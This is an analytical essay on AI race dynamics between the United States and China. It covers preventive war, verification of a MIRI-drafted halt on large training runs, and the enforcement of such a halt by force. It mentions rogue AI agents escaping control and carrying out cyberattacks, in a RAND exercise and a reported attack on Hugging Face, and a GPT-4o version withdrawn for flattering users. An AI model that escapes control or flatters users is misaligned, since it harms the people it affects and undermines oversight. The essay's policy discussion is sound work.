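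China's leaders may not want to stop the United States from building AGI first. They could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller gives this doubt as a reason why China might feel less threatened by American progress, but it could make a government that feared rogue AI feel more threatened.

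Threats of retaliation don't always deter a government that finds peace intolerable. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI could feel similarly desperate. A country leading in AI therefore has to convince its rivals that peace would be acceptable, as well as that war would hurt them. If it openly prepared to shut down their AI, peace would look less acceptable to them.

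He advises whoever leads the race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. Even if the American government followed this advice, it might have little effect, because companies trying to attract investors have a strong incentive to make bigger claims. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because telling leaders that powerful AI could transform the world might make them readier to attack, but not telling them seems crazy. He thinks the risk of conflict depends largely on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

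Some US officials already talk as though they were racing for advanced AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a commission advising Congress called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither statement shows that American leaders expect superintelligence, since a politician can say such things about ordinary commercial competition. In their view, China doesn't yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence.

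Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon much as Mueller does, by pointing out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI makes the balance of power harder to judge. Nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles, and tests of their capabilities are often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

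Fear of a first strike could also lead a weaker state to hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine, if it expected to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they would not do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep to such a rule. If a government automated its arsenal because it feared another country's AI, an error in its own AI could do more damage.

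A government that considers superintelligence a fantasy has no reason to bomb anyone to prevent it, but also no reason to make its own developers guard against losing control of one. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete", and a government that feels safe from its rivals could easily leave it out.

| What a government believes | Its reason to attack a rival | Its reason to be careful with its own AI |
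|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is not coming soon | Weak | Weak |
| It is coming, and its owner will control it | Fear of domination | Weak |
| It is coming, and it may escape control | Fear of domination and of rogue AI | Strong |

The second belief is probably the worst for everyone, because it encourages both attacks and haste. The third gives a government the most reasons to attack, but also something to negotiate about if its rival has the same fear. So the remedy for Clark's dilemma may be to tell leaders about both the power and the danger, since describing only the power would encourage the second belief.

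### Whether a lead would be decisive

A motive based on domination also depends on the belief that whoever gets AGI first will win everything. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this belief gives states an incentive to wage preventive war, but doubts that the race is winner-takes-all. Developers that solved alignment would still face other catastrophic risks, which could appear at any stage, even long after AGI was built. An owner would have to limit how it used its AGI to avoid a catastrophe that would also affect it.

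A government that wins the race to build an obedient AGI might still not dare to use many of the weapons it designs, if it can't rule out that one will escape and kill its own people. This argument is stronger for biological weapons than for attacks on computing. An AGI that could quietly disable foreign data centres might give its owner a decisive advantage while putting it in little physical danger, at least at first.

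In another chapter of the collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say they expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones without substantial gaps between them. They also think a temporary leader would be quite unsure how large its lead was and how long it would last, and would therefore be less tempted to do anything dramatic. The measured gaps between leading developers are often only weeks, which supports their view for now. If a government built AGI first, a rival three weeks behind might finish its own before the government had decided how to preserve its monopoly.

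Short leads would be less reassuring in a fast takeoff. Uncertainty about the size of its lead could also push a leader to act rather than wait. A cautious leader that thought it was anywhere from one month to a year ahead might wait for better information, but a frightened one might assume it had only a month.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that the risks of AGI may be anti-correlated, so that evidence against one increases another. For example, learning that misaligned AGI can't realistically take over might make catastrophic misuse more likely. This could also make it harder to reassure rivals. If American researchers proved that their AGI was completely obedient, China would have less reason to fear rogue AI but more reason to fear what the American government might order the AGI to do.

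### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but not how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty.

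She also expects AGI to calm relations once it exists. She sees it mainly as a forecasting tool that a government could use to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. If rivals used simulations with similar assumptions, they would be less likely to misread one another. She wants governments and companies to build separate systems with shared testing methods, so that nobody has to reveal secrets or trust one central machine.

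Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. He gives examples of competition leading companies to cut corners. Around 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

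Brundage describes several crises that a fast race would make more likely, including loss of control. In what he calls a flash war, automated military systems react to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. He also thinks fear of falling behind could lead a state to strike first, even with incomplete information. During the Cold War, the superpowers had many years to develop deterrence, hotlines and habits of talking to each other, whereas progress in AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

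Kreps and Brundage are partly discussing different technologies. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Shortening the wait from 25 years to 15 might still leave plenty of time for safety research, but shortening it from two years to one probably would not.

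Suppose, for illustration, that uncertainty about AI causes a 1 per cent risk of war each year. The total risk would be about 9.6 per cent over ten years, but only about 2 per cent over two. Rushing to shorten this period from ten years to two would therefore be worthwhile if it added less than about 7.6 percentage points to the risk of all other disasters, including rogue AI. Brundage would expect it to add more. Kreps would answer that a slow race could also produce dangerous systems, because states would build a patchwork of secret, unreliable near-AGIs.

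Her argument depends on governments being able to see one another's progress. She assumes moderate transparency, with published test results and visible amounts of computing power, but concedes that a state could lose out by opening up if its rival doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. A race tends to strengthen that preference, so it may be hard to have both speed and openness. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that worry Kreps and Brundage.

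A fast and open race would not solve the commitment problem, because a government that could watch its rival pull ahead would know when its last chance to attack was coming. Kreps's proposal is therefore most convincing if AGI turns out to be a forecasting tool that barely changes the balance of power. Her point about ambiguity still matters to people who want to slow AI development, because if governments couldn't see what others were doing, a slowdown would give them more years to imagine the worst.

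### A simulated response to rogue AI

Exercises offer a little evidence of how officials might think about rogue AI itself. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes one from the "Day After AGI" series, the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of the most senior security officials. They work out what the attack means for national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one to the president.

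Participants needed, among other things, to know who was behind the attack so that they could decide how to deal with other countries. OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had far better access to the evidence than a foreign government would have. A president whose country's power stations were failing might have to choose a response much sooner.

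Officials could mistake a rogue AI for a Chinese weapon and retaliate against China, or mistake a Chinese attack for an accident and do nothing. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project could encourage the second mistake by claiming that its AI agents had escaped. If such claims became common, other countries might not believe a government that really had lost control of a system and needed their help to contain it.

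The exercise offers less evidence about preventive attacks. The committee meets after the rogue agents have attacked, whereas a government considering a pivotal act would have to use force before any disaster. The committee also represents only the United States, so the exercise can't show how Chinese officials would interpret its decisions. And participants don't face real consequences for recommending a dangerous step.

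RAND sensibly presents its findings as only an initial view of the issues that policymakers may face. Exercises like this are better for learning what information officials will ask for than for predicting whether a president will order an attack. Participants in this one wanted to know who or what was responsible, which a government would also need to know before it blamed a rival for a rogue AI's attack.

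## Stopping dangerous AI by agreement, and who enforces it

A government that knew what its rivals' AI developers were doing would have less need to guess who had caused an attack and less reason to launch one. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways for states to get that knowledge or stay safe without it, and their proposals respond to different fears. If states mainly fear domination, assuring each of them that no rival can suddenly overpower it may be enough. If they mainly fear rogue AI, somebody has to stop every careless developer, and governments have to decide what to do about any that refuse to stop.

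### A verified halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, distinguishes a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to impose one. It recommends building the Off Switch first, because people who doubt that a Halt is necessary can still agree that humanity should be able to impose one.

In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council would oversee a technical body that tracks chips and inspects data centres. The team thinks no smaller agreement would work. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if only the United States and China paused, the next country might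 catch up in a couple of years.

The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and anything smaller would need no permission. Some well-known models already exceed the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

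The team also wants every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. That limit would soon become useless if algorithms kept improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then be searching for ordinary computers in people's homes. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

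If a halt stopped everyone's AI from improving, AI would no longer shift the balance of power very much, so states would have less reason for a preventive attack. No leader would need a pivotal act either, because nobody would be close to building rogue AI. But these benefits would last only as long as the halt, and the team thinks solving alignment could take decades. If the agreement had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 54 per cent chance of lasting twenty years.

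The agreement could collapse suddenly, because the draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can still run today's AI. A country that withdrew could start a large training run almost at once. The team acknowledges that if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country that withdrew might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. It decided that this wasn't clearly worth losing useful AI. The country with the most chips would also start any new race ahead, much as the United States would have if the Baruch Plan had broken down.

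### Making attacks pointless

Mazarr calls his alternative to mutual sabotage "Resilient Equilibrium". He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and to become powerful in some fields long before others. Testing discoveries and building factories will take time, so a lead in AI may take years to become a military advantage. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country becomes able to dominate the rest, and so no obvious last chance for the others to stop it.

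Under his plan, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that neither would trust a promise alone, so each would also gather better intelligence on the other's progress and invest enough in its own AI to avoid falling far behind. Above all, each would prepare its power grids, computer networks and emergency services to keep working through attacks and accidents, and would keep enough forces intact to retaliate.

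In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider a more dangerous situation, an all-out race in which states expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Like a government with a secure second strike, one that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to rush into an attack to prevent it.

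A government can start on either plan without a rival's consent, which is a large advantage over a halt. But both plans can conflict with efforts to reassure rivals. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that a country can avert a preventive attack by making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, or making peace more attractive. He points out that a country can't both protect its AI as fully as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. For example, hiding and scattering data centres makes them hard to bomb but also hard to inspect.

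Neither plan would stop a careless developer. Mazarr expects a long series of separate incidents, including some in which AI causes unintended harm, and he thinks a well-prepared country can withstand them. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such incident. But if a single rogue system could kill everyone, preparing hospitals and power stations for disruption would not be enough, and a leader who believed in that danger would still want to stop other people's projects. Both plans therefore address the fear of domination much more than the fear of rogue AI.

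### A cartel for military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that any treaty could limit AI itself. They propose making AI weapons easy to tell apart from civilian products instead, so that governments could see what their rivals were building and might later agree to limit some of it.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as long-range missiles and space rockets did. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s, the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space agencies kept their rockets above ground and designed them to carry heavier loads. Nobody made these choices to help arms inspectors, but they let anyone with a satellite see the difference. Governments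 could deliberately make military AI distinguishable too, for instance by running it on separate networks and special chips, or by building a hidden digital mark into it.

Vaynman and Volpe would have a cartel of the leading states and companies enforce these rules by refusing to sell advanced military AI to countries that didn't follow them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, works similarly. It barred India from buying sensitive technology until 2008. Companies might join because governments are big customers. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

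This could make secret rearmament harder, but a company could obey every rule about military AI and still lose control of a civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel is possible only if the first state to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its adversaries and nobody can keep a secret lead for long. Otherwise the temptation to cheat would be too strong. Their plan is therefore most practical when governments have little reason to fear a decisive strategic advantage, which is also when preventive war is least likely.

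### What inspectors would have to establish

The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a halt could be verified because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on them.

| Question | How inspectors could find out | Main difficulty |
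|---|---|---|
| Where are the existing chips? | Sales records, electricity use, satellites, informers | Owners can hide small groups of chips |
| Where do new chips go? | Checks at the few factories that make them | Smuggling, and growing production in China |
| What are the chips doing? | Inspectors on site, cameras, slower connections between chips | Secure remote monitoring may take years to develop |
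| Is anyone improving the algorithms? | Interviews with researchers, checks of training code | Ideas leave little physical trace |
| Are existing models already dangerous? | Tests, and monitoring of how people use them | Inspectors would have to watch use as well as training |

The team thinks intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about 1,000, and it expects groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. It calculates that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 would take about twelve days, so a secret project could break the limit with a data centre that spies might miss. The project would struggle to go much further, because a training run a hundred times larger would take those 1,000 chips more than three years.

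Inspectors could use the connections between chips to tell whether the chips are training a new model or only running an old one. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would prevent training while still letting the chips run existing models. This helps only if those models are safe to run. The team judged in August 2025 that the models existing then didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. The models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, so governments would have to check that judgement again before relying on it.

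### Civilian and military work on the same computers

Vaynman and Volpe call proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed". A nuclear inspector who visits a power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector who examines an AI model's code, data and uses might learn how an army moves supplies, where its software is weak, and what makes a company's product better than its competitors'. The same model could serve both military and commercial purposes, so inspectors couldn't avoid the military parts. A government might have to choose between an agreement it can't verify and inspections that help its enemies.

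MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem. Its limits apply to all large training runs, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model was civilian or military. They would need to know how large the run was and whether it used approved methods. But developers would have to show officials all the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, under supervision, which would still expose many secrets.

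The draft allows gentler checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. The team concedes that other members may find this unfair. Armed forces and intelligence agencies, which have some of the strongest reasons to cheat, would also face the lightest inspections.

Brundage suggests that governments could account for how they had used most of their computing power, and then try to reduce the rest, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. The accounts would have to be extremely accurate. A country with a million H100s that could explain what 98 per cent of them were doing would still have 20,000 unexplained, enough to reach MIRI's limit in about 14 hours.

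### Force under an agreement

In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on training AI with more than a set amount of computing power, with no exemptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would track every GPU sold, and members of the agreement would enforce the ban by airstrike if necessary. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, members should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. He also argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He reasoned that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, while a nuclear war would leave survivors.

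Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if the target is close to building superintelligence. Suppose an airstrike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. The expected death toll is then 2.5 per cent of the world's population, so the strike saves lives on average only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, not counting future generations. Yudkowsky would say that a strike on a nearly finished superintelligence easily meets this test.

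A training run just above 10^24 FLOP doesn't meet it. By the MIRI Technical Governance Team's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that by mid-2025, and none caused human extinction. A coalition that enforced the draft would therefore threaten force over a run that was almost certainly harmless in itself, to stop larger ones that might follow. A rival could easily doubt such a threat. But a low limit also gives governments time to try other measures. The draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and only later allows members to use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. The team also hopes for chips that the council could switch off remotely, which would allow enforcement without bombs, but it expects secure versions of such controls to take another two to five years.

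Brundage also accepts military threats as a last resort, after chip sale limits, tariffs and embargoes. He admits this may look very similar to the preemptive war he warns against. The difference, in his view, is that force under an agreement is a response to a breach of well-defined standards, while a preemptive strike happens partly because no such standards exist.

A missile strike would do the same damage whether or not it enforced published standards, but the standards could change how a target behaves. A government can avoid an attack by staying within a published limit, whereas a government that fears a pivotal act has to guess what its rival will tolerate. If several governments have to agree that a breach has occurred, one government's mistake is also less likely to start a war.

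The target would also have less reason to expect to be conquered afterwards, because the members of a halt, unlike a leader that carries out a pivotal act, would have given up building a very powerful AI. But this would reassure the target only if it believed that the members were obeying their own rules, and a country outside the agreement might have no inspectors in American or Chinese data centres.

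### A state that never signed

Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Countries that joined could own and even make chips under supervision. The team thinks these incentives, along with American and Chinese influence, would bring in nearly every other state. That seems plausible for countries that can't make advanced chips themselves.

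Nuclear weapons are a less reassuring precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. The world has survived these exceptions, but the team argues that it could not survive even one country building superintelligence, an outcome the team compares to a full thermonuclear war. Members of the team's agreement would have to help with reasonable measures against such a country, or at least not obstruct them.

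Brundage's distinction is weakest when the target never signed the treaty, because treaties don't normally bind countries that haven't consented to them. The coalition could claim self-defence, but that claim is hard to defend when the danger may be years away, as Israel found after it bombed Osirak. The target would see a group of powerful countries using force to impose their own rules. But it would know those rules in advance, and it might have few allies willing to fight for it, which would make a wider war less likely.

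If the country outside the agreement had nuclear weapons, an airstrike would be about as dangerous as a pivotal act against the same target, so the coalition would mostly have to rely on denying it chips. This could work for a long time against Russia or North Korea, neither of which can make advanced AI chips, but only if the research ban also held. Otherwise, new research would make the chips they already had more useful every year.

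### A suspected secret project

Suppose China has signed, and American spies report that it is secretly training a large model at a military base. Under the draft, the United States would have other sources of information besides its spies. Members would update their lists of chips at least every 90 days, protect whistleblowers and accept challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at another member's request.

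Even a refusal would be informative. In an earlier example, intelligence agencies raised two false alarms for every correct one. Suppose that guilty governments refuse an inspection nine times in ten, and innocent ones refuse one time in ten because they have other secrets to protect. A refusal then raises the chance that the alarm was correct from about one in three to about four in five. But if a coalition attacked after every refusal, about one in five of its attacks would still hit an innocent country.

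The draft also removes the need to prove what a violator intended. Anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. This makes violations easier to judge, but a company that carelessly ran an oversized experiment would come under the same suspicion as a government trying to dominate the world. A member that discovers such a run on its own territory must stop and report it, which gives an innocent government a way to clear itself.

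It is much less clear who could act against a guilty country. The council decides by consensus, and the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Baruch had refused to allow such a veto. The veto makes the MIRI team's agreement easier for the two leading countries to sign but harder to enforce against them. The council would have to approve a challenge inspection, and if the usual consensus rule applied, China could block one on its own territory.

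The United States would then have to decide alone what to do, relying on its own intelligence, which the draft encourages both countries to keep gathering. The team expects that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they chose force instead, one nuclear power would be preventively attacking another, though with better information than it would have had without the agreement.

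Obeying the agreement would also make each member easier to attack, because its chips would be in a limited number of places known to its rivals. The team regards this as an advantage, since a country whose data centres others can quickly disable has less reason to break the rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as low under a halt and high under mutual threats of sabotage. The low rating is believable while both leading countries want the halt, because neither has much reason to attack. If one of them changed its mind, the situation would start to resemble mutual sabotage, with each country knowing more about where the other's chips were.

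### Agreeing on less than a halt

The team wrote in November 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for its proposed agreement. But late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The team proposes that states begin with openness and confidence-building, and add restrictions as support grows.

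Brundage thinks the United States and China could agree on some standards without either giving up its position in the AI race. Neither wants the other to lose control of its AI, and neither wants terrorists to steal a leading model or use one to make biological weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Brundage would add minimum security standards for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects, though a government that relied on mutual sabotage might oppose them.

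These steps would not prevent a company from building rogue AI, but they would train inspectors, test ways of monitoring chips and give officials in both countries people to call in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed the need for one, and Brundage wants an AI equivalent in place before the first serious emergency.

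Moving in stages takes time, and a halt becomes harder to verify as chips spread and algorithms improve. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991. If the computing power needed to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today kept falling by a factor of three each year for nine years, it would drop to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in less than an hour.
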